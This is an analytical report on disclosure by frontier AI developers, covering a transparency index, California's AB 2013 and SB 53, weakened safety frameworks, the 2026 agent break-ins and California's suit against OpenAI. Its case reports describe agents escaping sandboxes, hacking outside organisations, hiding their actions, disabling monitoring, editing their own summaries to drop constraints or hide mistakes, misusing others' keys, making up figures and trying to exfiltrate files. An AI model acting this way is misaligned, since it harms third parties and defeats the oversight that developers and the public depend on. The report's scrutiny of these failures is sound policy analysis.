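Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. They published many test results, but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

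A high score on the Index does not mean that a model is safe. Companies earn points for publishing an answer, whether or not the answer is reassuring or even true. Many of the questions, such as those on water use and the pay of data workers, also have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. (Klyman, one of the lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. The team had settled the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.)

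### Why the largest developers score in the middle

The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

If so, companies benefit from openness only up to a point. Suppose a company gets bad publicity when it is among the three lowest scorers but gains nothing from rising further. Because each disclosure has some downside, it publishes just enough to get out of the bottom three. Under full unravelling, each company would keep publishing to distinguish itself from those just below it.

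The scores fit this explanation only loosely. Alibaba and DeepSeek are also in the middle group, though they do not belong to the Forum. Meta's score halved in a year, which is odd for a company trying to protect its rank.

Companies could get similar scores because disclosure carries similar risks for them, even if none of them thought about its rank. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI disclosed, plus others that OpenAI did not. Amazon's and Google's disclosures were also very similar. This overlap suggests that these companies can reveal the same facts at little risk and that other facts are riskier to reveal, particularly details of training data, which could help a rival or attract a copyright claim.

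The list of high scorers supports the cost explanation. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which can ask detailed questions before they buy. None of the three trains models that compete with the most capable ones, so they have fewer secrets that a frontier developer would want. Amazon also focuses on business customers but competes at the frontier, and it scored in the middle.

Companies published roughly what the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts. They advertised their models' abilities and said little about the inputs used to build them. They published more risk evaluations than the desire for sales alone would explain, though in a form that outsiders could seldom check.

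Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is poor evidence that the Code made them more open, because companies that already published a lot had less to lose by signing, and the researchers finished scoring within about two months of the EU's duties taking effect. Outsiders also cannot easily audit compliance with the Code, because the model reports it requires go to the AI Office in confidence.

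### California's law on training data

One of the new laws, California's AB 2013, covers the subject on which companies disclosed least, their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53, and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of that data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 kinds of information that the summary must contain, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The statute does not define how detailed the summary must be.

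*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a January 2026 paper on the law, compares the summaries published by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a short document, OpenAI says it uses public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic published the most detailed summary and tried to address every item on the list. The paper concludes that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models.

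The law therefore led every major company the paper examined to publish documents, but left them almost as free as before to decide how much detail to include. Anthropic had also disclosed more than OpenAI in the Index, when neither had to disclose anything.

Google states that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some of them contain personal information. Such a broad warning protects the company but tells readers very little. Something similar happened when American law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen. More foods listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers were less likely to be penalized for listing sesame unnecessarily than for leaving it out.

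A developer also has strong reasons to stay vague. AB 2013 does not assign an agency to enforce it. Enforcement would probably come through California's general unfair competition law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. A frank summary could help a copyright owner sue, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* argues that a developer might rationally break the disclosure law to avoid the more serious copyright liability. A false summary would also be hard to detect, because people who can only use a model cannot confirm what it was trained on.

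Some of the vagueness came from the legislature. The bill originally asked for "a description" of the data, but legislators changed this to a high-level summary after companies objected that the bill protected trade secrets too weakly. They later let developers give ranges instead of exact figures. The European Commission instead issued a standard template in July 2025 for the training-data summaries required in the EU, with fines possible from August 2026. If companies all use the template, readers can at least see which ones gave little detail in a section.

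xAI, one of the two lowest scorers in the Index, sued in federal court to block AB 2013. It argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and the First Amendment by compelling speech. It also argued that the law does not make clear how consumers would use the information, so that the real beneficiaries would be competitors.

The summaries from Google and OpenAI weaken the first argument and strengthen the last. A rival could learn almost nothing about training from them, so if they satisfy the law, xAI could comply without giving away a secret, but consumers learn almost nothing from them either. A stricter law would be more useful to consumers but would also give xAI a better case.

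### How developers rewrite their safety frameworks

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and companies have not always kept such promises on time. Google did not publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after it released the model. The Index now gives credit for risk evaluations only if a company publishes them when it releases the model.

Companies can also publish a framework as promised and later change it. Twelve developers have published one since the 2024 Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve and pointed out that outsiders need a record of changes to tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it.

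Under SB 53, a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less, or less precisely. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks to test whether the frameworks had become weaker. For each of 12 revisions, he traced every commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

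Of the 306 material changes companies made to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. That share includes changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, which Zhu counted as weakening. Without them the share is 70%.

The same companies added 173 new commitments. Including the existing commitments they strengthened, about 250 changes increased what the companies had committed to, and 230 reduced it. These counts cannot show whether the new promises matter as much as the old ones that were loosened, because a promise to pause development counts the same as a promise to consult a particular committee.

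Several of the changes replaced something an outsider could check with something that depends on judgement:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024 | A substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | A list of what its monitoring after release draws on | The phrase "post-market monitoring" |
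| OpenAI | A commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access | A clause that leaves third-party evaluation to its discretion |
| xAI | A commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards | A weaker commitment in its place |

Other changes made a company's precautions depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's second version allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's third version lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic's third version dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under rules like these, one developer's admission that its safeguards are weak could give the others a reason to relax theirs.

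### Whether the law made the frameworks vaguer

Companies were loosening their commitments before SB 53 took effect. In revisions that Zhu dated before January 2026, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. This would be surprising if the threat of fines were the main cause.

The comparison does not rule out the law as a cause either. Each period contains only six revisions, from different mixes of companies. Developers also knew that the law was coming, so some may have loosened their frameworks in advance. Other explanations are just as plausible. Competition had increased, and some early commitments may have been impossible to carry out. For example, a company cannot tell when it has crossed a threshold of twice the earlier rate of progress if it cannot measure that rate.

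Companies may also separate the promises that carry legal penalties from those that do not. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has moved commitments on security audits from the policy to the framework. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed its AI safety bill, and designed it to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

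This could help a company stay ambitious in its voluntary policy without risking a fine for each promise. It could also leave the enforceable document with little beyond what the statutes demand. Readers now have to follow both documents, and cannot always do so. Anthropic's compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but the company has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

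The justification that SB 53 requires for a revised framework explains why a company made its changes, but it need not list them all. Zhu therefore asked how many material changes a reader could identify from the company's own account of a revision. (xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so this part covers eight revisions by the other six companies.)

The accounts omitted 30% of the changes entirely. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not the change itself or its direction. For example, Google DeepMind's announcement of the revision that removed the 2x figure described its capability levels as "sharpened". The accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. They failed to identify 60% of all material changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards.

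The figures depend a good deal on method. If Zhu counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the share of changes that readers could not identify falls from 64% to 49%. He designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and the coders who checked his work were all Claude models. They agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but less well on whether a company had announced the change, so the finding on the direction of the changes is firmer than the one on announcements. Zhu does not claim that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write an announcement may be more interested in what is new.

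He proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing every edit would provide much of this information. Anthropic has published such copies for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest, which contained 86 material changes. The EU's AI Office could compare versions without a new law, because companies that have signed the Code must send the office each update within five business days.

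Legislators could also set a minimum level of detail for frameworks, which would stop a company from escaping liability by writing vaguely. *Trust but Verify*, a guide that Singer and colleagues published a year after SB 53 passed, still lists how detailed a framework should be among the choices California has to make.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 depended on how to interpret a vague sentence. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the label as a precaution.

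The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken California's law. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which it said requires the safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on their own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

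Both sides argued from documents OpenAI had published, so disclosure did let an outsider challenge the company. But OpenAI had written the rule, and it explained what the rule meant in the same report that announced a model the rule might apply to. A court could reject that explanation, but ambiguous wording makes it easier for a company to claim SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

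The case could also encourage developers to underrate their models' risks. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by labelling the model "High" when it could have waited for firmer evidence. A less cautious developer would have given the model a lower rating, and the Midas Project would have had no published rule to hold it to. Mandatory publication of test results creates the same incentive. A regulator could reduce it by setting its own criteria for when a model counts as high-risk, or by having someone other than the developer check the rating.

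California has no routine check of that kind. ARI's policy brief *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex reached the public similarly, through a non-profit and a magazine. Neither had the internal access to check which safeguards OpenAI was using.

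In July, after OpenAI's models had caused a more serious incident, experts raised the matter again. Fortune (2026) reported that some doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. Outsiders have even less information about these models than about models on sale.

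## Case reports: how developers disclosed the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public learned more than usual about the models developers use internally, because AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts that a developer will stay silent about an accident that harms strangers unless a victim is likely to reveal it. These incidents are a fair test of that prediction because the news was bad, several of the models were unreleased, and it was doubtful whether any law required the developers to report.

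### Who revealed what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* dates the agents' actions to 9–13 July and Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report, and announced this the next day. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that by then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

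The table lists the main incidents, roughly in the order they became public. Google confirmed its incident only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Delays are counted from the event unless the entry gives another starting point, because developers seldom reveal when they found out.

| Incident | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who revealed it first | Delay | Duty to report |
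|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**: agents broke into Hugging Face, 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | 3 days from the end of the attack; 1 day from OpenAI's discovery | Arguable under SB 53 |
| **Anthropic**: models breached three organisations, from April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months from the earliest breach | Probably none |
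| **Meta**: a system hacked into places it should not have | Unclear | 5 August | Meta | Months | Probably none |
| **Google**: an incident the company later confirmed | Unclear | After late July | The Wall Street Journal | Unclear | Unclear |
| **OpenAI**: agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts, spring | Before outsiders published; exact date unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers | 3 to 6 months | None |
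| **OpenAI**: intrusion into RubyGems, May | Unclear | By 16 September | Third parties | At most 4½ months | Probably none under SB 53; unsettled in the EU |
| **OpenAI**: agents used US government websites in unexpected ways, summer | During a later review | Late September | OpenAI | Weeks or months | None |
| **OpenAI**: an agent left its sandbox during training, 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | OpenAI | At most 5 days | Arguable under SB 53 |
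| **OpenAI**: agents reached non-public data on Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal, June | Unclear | By 16 November | Unclear | At most 5½ months | Probably none under SB 53 |

OpenAI quickly disclosed the Hugging Face attack and the September escape, the only two cases with a known date of discovery, but these may not be typical. OpenAI's staff also knew about the German wiki, and the company said nothing until outsiders published. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a general pattern of AI companies disclosing such events weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

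A long delay in disclosure can result from slow detection rather than concealment. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to recognise that its own agents were responsible. It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Better monitoring would have shortened that delay, but a duty to publish known incidents would not have.

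### Did candour spread, or did outsiders force it?

If unravelling was at work, one company's admission should have made the others' silence look worse and prompted them to come forward. The dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement and Meta followed six days later. In between, KQED reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no similar incidents, and noted that they might still have had some. Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI acknowledged incidents afterwards.

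Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for this reading, because Anthropic revealed the breaches itself. Engadget reports that Anthropic's Claude models infiltrated three outside organisations, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. Anthropic may have decided that silence had become suspicious once people knew that such accidents happened. But the attack on Hugging Face may have prompted it to search old test records and find breaches it had missed, in which case it had nothing to disclose before. Or it may have feared that one of the three organisations would find traces of the intrusion and announce it, as Hugging Face had.

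The same explanations could apply to Meta. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists it with Anthropic and Moonshot among companies that reported months after the fact. Meta also had an easier decision than OpenAI, because the third company to admit a break-in attracts less attention than the first, and silence had become more suspicious by then. Google seems to have disclosed because its incident had already been reported, although it could have declined to comment, so its confirmation did add something.

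OpenAI's own record on disclosure was mixed. Hugging Face's announcement made it risky to hide the July attack, but OpenAI supplied facts that Hugging Face could not have known, such as the part played by an unreleased model. On 20 July, OpenAI had also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about another internal model that had failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not caught. No victim had forced that disclosure, although KQED reports that the model had posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where somebody might have noticed.

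OpenAI's nondisclosure of the German wiki episode is the strongest evidence against unravelling. On 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Customers and officials were paying close attention to its accidents, so it had much to lose from another omission. Nine days later, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

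CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Some threshold is reasonable, since no company can publish every odd thing a model does. But leaving out behaviour because it resembles an earlier case hides how often it happens. Readers who know that agents used an outside website without permission cannot tell whether this happened twice or 200 times.

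Third parties also reported the RubyGems intrusion before OpenAI acknowledged it. OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion earlier, but it did know about the wiki, which makes ignorance a less convincing excuse. It is less clear how the Australian case became public. OpenAI has said it notified affected organisations, and a company that tells a government its agents were on official websites can hardly expect the matter to stay private.

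Legal pressure also makes it harder to tell whether a disclosure was voluntary. In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its long account. The account must have taken more than two days to prepare, but the coalition's letter may have influenced it. When OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had visited sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, California was already investigating too.

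Competitors can also expose incidents. In October the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Competitors can do this only with models they can run, so they cannot check models that a developer keeps to itself.

OpenAI's admission in July probably helped prompt Anthropic and Meta to disclose their own incidents, while most of what the public first learned about OpenAI's came from outsiders. In nearly all these cases the agents had reached someone else's computers, so the developer had some reason to fear that the news would come out anyway.

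### OpenAI's reporting framework

The wiki report led OpenAI to promise a disclosure policy, which the company published on 16 September, 12 days after the researchers' findings. The policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, and presents six reports. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so unauthorised activity can qualify even if it doesn't breach anyone's security.

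Any employee may flag an incident. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- incidents that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- incidents that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days;
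- incidents that need a larger investigation, perhaps including notice to third parties, which have no fixed deadline.

Without holidays, OpenAI's deadlines of six and 12 business days equal eight and 16 calendar days. The longer one is about the same as the 15 days California allows for a critical safety incident. But California shortens its deadline when the danger is greater, while OpenAI sets no deadline for the most complex cases, which go on a slow track. The Hugging Face attack, which did most to create demand for the framework, would have gone on that track, OpenAI said, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

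Developers have good reasons to take longer to disclose an attack when another company's security is involved. But in July, OpenAI published a short notice the day after it traced an attack, and it published a detailed account 36 days later. A rule could require both. Early notices will sometimes be incomplete, and OpenAI has updated even its detailed report, but readers can allow for that if the notice is marked as preliminary.

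Only OpenAI employees decide what to publish. According to Reuters, the company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It also said it would develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and it is working on a way to report incidents to the US government. For now, the framework removes one of OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing the wiki episode, because it covers incidents that are not security breaches. Staff could still decide not to report a case because it too closely resembled an earlier one.

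ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises the six reports:

- An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 cases of summary editing.
- GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misbehaviour.
- A model looking for earnings figures used other people's access keys without permission. When that failed, it made up the figures.
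- A model that had answered a question about the sizes of lakes uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents whose task allowed only local files shared them through a public website.

Nothing in these reports would help to sell a model, and outsiders could hardly have discovered what a model wrote in its own summaries during training. The reports are therefore better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose which cases to include, and it warned that they did not cover all known cases or the full range of severity and should not be taken as a measure of how often misalignment occurs.

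Some of the incidents were also months old when OpenAI published them. OpenAI described them as behaviour observed in the last six months, but The Indian Express dates the upload of a file for citation to October 2025, about 11 months before publication, and the file-sharing case to April 2026. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it had several cases to report together or a system card to include them in. The new deadlines should visibly shorten these delays if OpenAI keeps to them, but outsiders can check whether it does only when a report gives the date an employee flagged the incident.

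### Whether SB 53 required a report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents, a category defined in law. The break-ins of 2026 mostly fall outside that category, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining provision covers models that deceive their own developer. KQED concludes that the law did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests, because it covers tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability inside a sealed environment. The Korea Times reports that the agent tried to hide its actions. A prosecutor could argue that this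 deception falls outside the exclusion, but would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" might help the state show this.

Two later events raise the same issue. The September escape happened during training, not in an evaluation. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for tests would not obviously apply to either event, but the state would still have to prove deception and increased catastrophic risk. The wiki posts fall well short of the definition.

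There is no public confirmation that OpenAI reported any of these events to California's Office of Emergency Services. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, which may or may not have included that office. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since members of the public may do so (CalMatters, 2025). The short form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to CounselStack's text of the statute. The state keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders may never find out who filed one.

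The monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53 would close part of the gap. It concerns breaches of a third party's confidential information, so it would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, and probably to the Australian websites if agents did reach non-public data there. It would not have covered the wiki, where the agents wrote on public pages. Whether it would have covered RubyGems depends on whether the intrusion put confidential information at risk.

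The legislature would have to add unauthorised access to the list of critical safety incidents to make developers report such events as well as look for them. The reports would still be confidential unless it changed that too. At the start of October, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Governor Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. The article did not link these measures to OpenAI's proposal.

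### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, the first state lawsuit over the agents' attacks. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

The suit makes two claims. Neither depends on SB 53, so the state does not have to prove that a critical safety incident occurred. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI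 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs its value to society.

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Even so, an order to change its practices or the loss of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

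Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the cases to the public. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 comparable attacks, but OpenAI's admission concerned losses of control, most of which may have harmed nobody.

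The number became public through a state investigation. Although vague, it is a rough measure of how often OpenAI's agents got out of control, which OpenAI's six reports expressly did not provide. By the day of the suit, more than 40 business days had passed since OpenAI published its framework, long enough for both of its deadlines to expire on anything flagged in the first month. The 50 or more undisclosed cases could be older, under long investigation, or not serious enough to publish in OpenAI's view, and outsiders cannot tell which.

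Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop and requoted in The Vanguard USA, describes OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this, saying the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations.

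Pusateri added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Admissions by Anthropic, Google and Meta support his point that the technical problem is shared, and the suit does not name them as defendants. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. That other laboratories share the problem would also be a poor defence if the state can prove that OpenAI misled people about its controls or withheld answers from investigators.

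### Whether the suit rewards or deters candour

Much of the complaint relies on what OpenAI disclosed. Bonta cites its October report on agents that could disable monitoring, and a research paper it published a month later on how models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He alleges that after the escape of 20 September OpenAI noticed the agent's behaviour within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. Outsiders could not have found this out on their own. Another developer with similar findings may conclude that it is safer not to publish them, or not to write them down, as the theory of liability predicts.

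The two legal claims create different incentives. A company that had disclosed all 80 incidents would be harder to accuse of misleading the public, so the unfair competition claim gives developers a reason to report more. It also gives them a reason to make fewer reassuring statements about their controls, which is easier. The nuisance claim penalises dangerous testing whether or not the company admits to it, so voluntary disclosure mainly gives the state evidence, unless the court credits the company for it when deciding on a remedy.

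The suit's effect on disclosure will probably depend on the kind of incident. When agents enter someone else's systems, the victim or a researcher may well reveal it, and a company that stayed silent then looks worse than one that spoke first. The suit strengthens this incentive to disclose. When the failure stays inside the company, outsiders are unlikely to learn of it and publishing carries a real legal risk, so the suit makes silence more attractive.

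California's treatment of Anthropic may influence other developers more than the verdict against OpenAI. Anthropic announced its three breaches before any outsider did. If the state sues Anthropic based on that announcement, developers will have good reason to think that disclosing a breach won't protect them. If the state takes no action, or asks for less because Anthropic came forward, they will have some evidence that early disclosure helps.

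## Case reports: models held back and the dispute over why

A developer has little to gain from admitting that its agents broke into another company, but announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can make it look both responsible and far ahead of its rivals. Outsiders therefore tend to argue about a large developer's motive when it holds a model back.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs, but at first it released only a weaker version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to spread misinformation. It released the larger versions in stages over the next nine months, and the fear proved overblown, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

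The rival explanation is that OpenAI wanted attention. It sold no products at the time, so attention could bring it staff and investors but not customers. Having no products also meant that it lost almost nothing by delaying, so the delay is consistent with either motive. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers the fear reasonable for its time, since OpenAI did not know what effect text on demand would have. The fear could have been sincere even though it was mistaken, but GPT-2 gave sceptics an example to cite when another company made a similar claim.

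### What Anthropic withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

Anthropic's reason was the model's skill at hacking. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other developers built similar models. It said it would not release models this capable more widely until it had better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous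 model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision to hold the model back did not stem from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it rates the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low. Anthropic therefore did more than its published rules required, which counts in its favour. But it had no published test for deciding when the danger had passed, so outsiders could not check whether it released the model too early or too late.

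### Whether the danger was real

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

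The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no staff defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a later round of tests, the model also completed the institute's other simulation, which it had failed the first time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* adds that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than the institute's trend predicted, even though the institute had already revised that trend upwards.

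Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of tests and separated two skills. At one of them, exploiting flaws (turning them into working attacks), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (margin of error: three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools.

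These results rule out the simplest accusation, that Anthropic invented the danger, but they do not show that the danger was why it held the model back.

### Whether Anthropic had enough computing power

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic could not have served the model to the public even if it had wanted to. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this accusation grew louder as Anthropic's services became less reliable. Anthropic replied that it had held the model back purely for safety reasons.

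The sceptics' best evidence is a draft blog post that Anthropic published by accident. In it, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient" before any general release. The Information, which quotes the draft, also reports that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months and that its servers could not keep up with demand.

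About a month before the public release, Anthropic secured more computing power by agreeing to use all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to a press report that Parekh quotes in *AI*. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists new computing deals like this among the competing explanations for the release's timing.

Prices support the same conclusion. Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. The public version cost $10 and $50, or 60% less. If the price follows the cost of running the model, Anthropic had made it much more efficient, as the leaked draft said it must. But Anthropic could also have set the first price high simply because few partners would pay it.

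The $100 million of free use is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue at the sales rate The Information gives, so it does not show that the company had plenty of capacity.

A chip shortage might have delayed a general release even without concern about hacking, but that concern better explains who got the model and what they could do with it. A company that cared only about profit and had too few chips would have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead limited its partners to cybersecurity work and gave much of the access away, some of it to people who maintain free software.

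### Whether it was publicity

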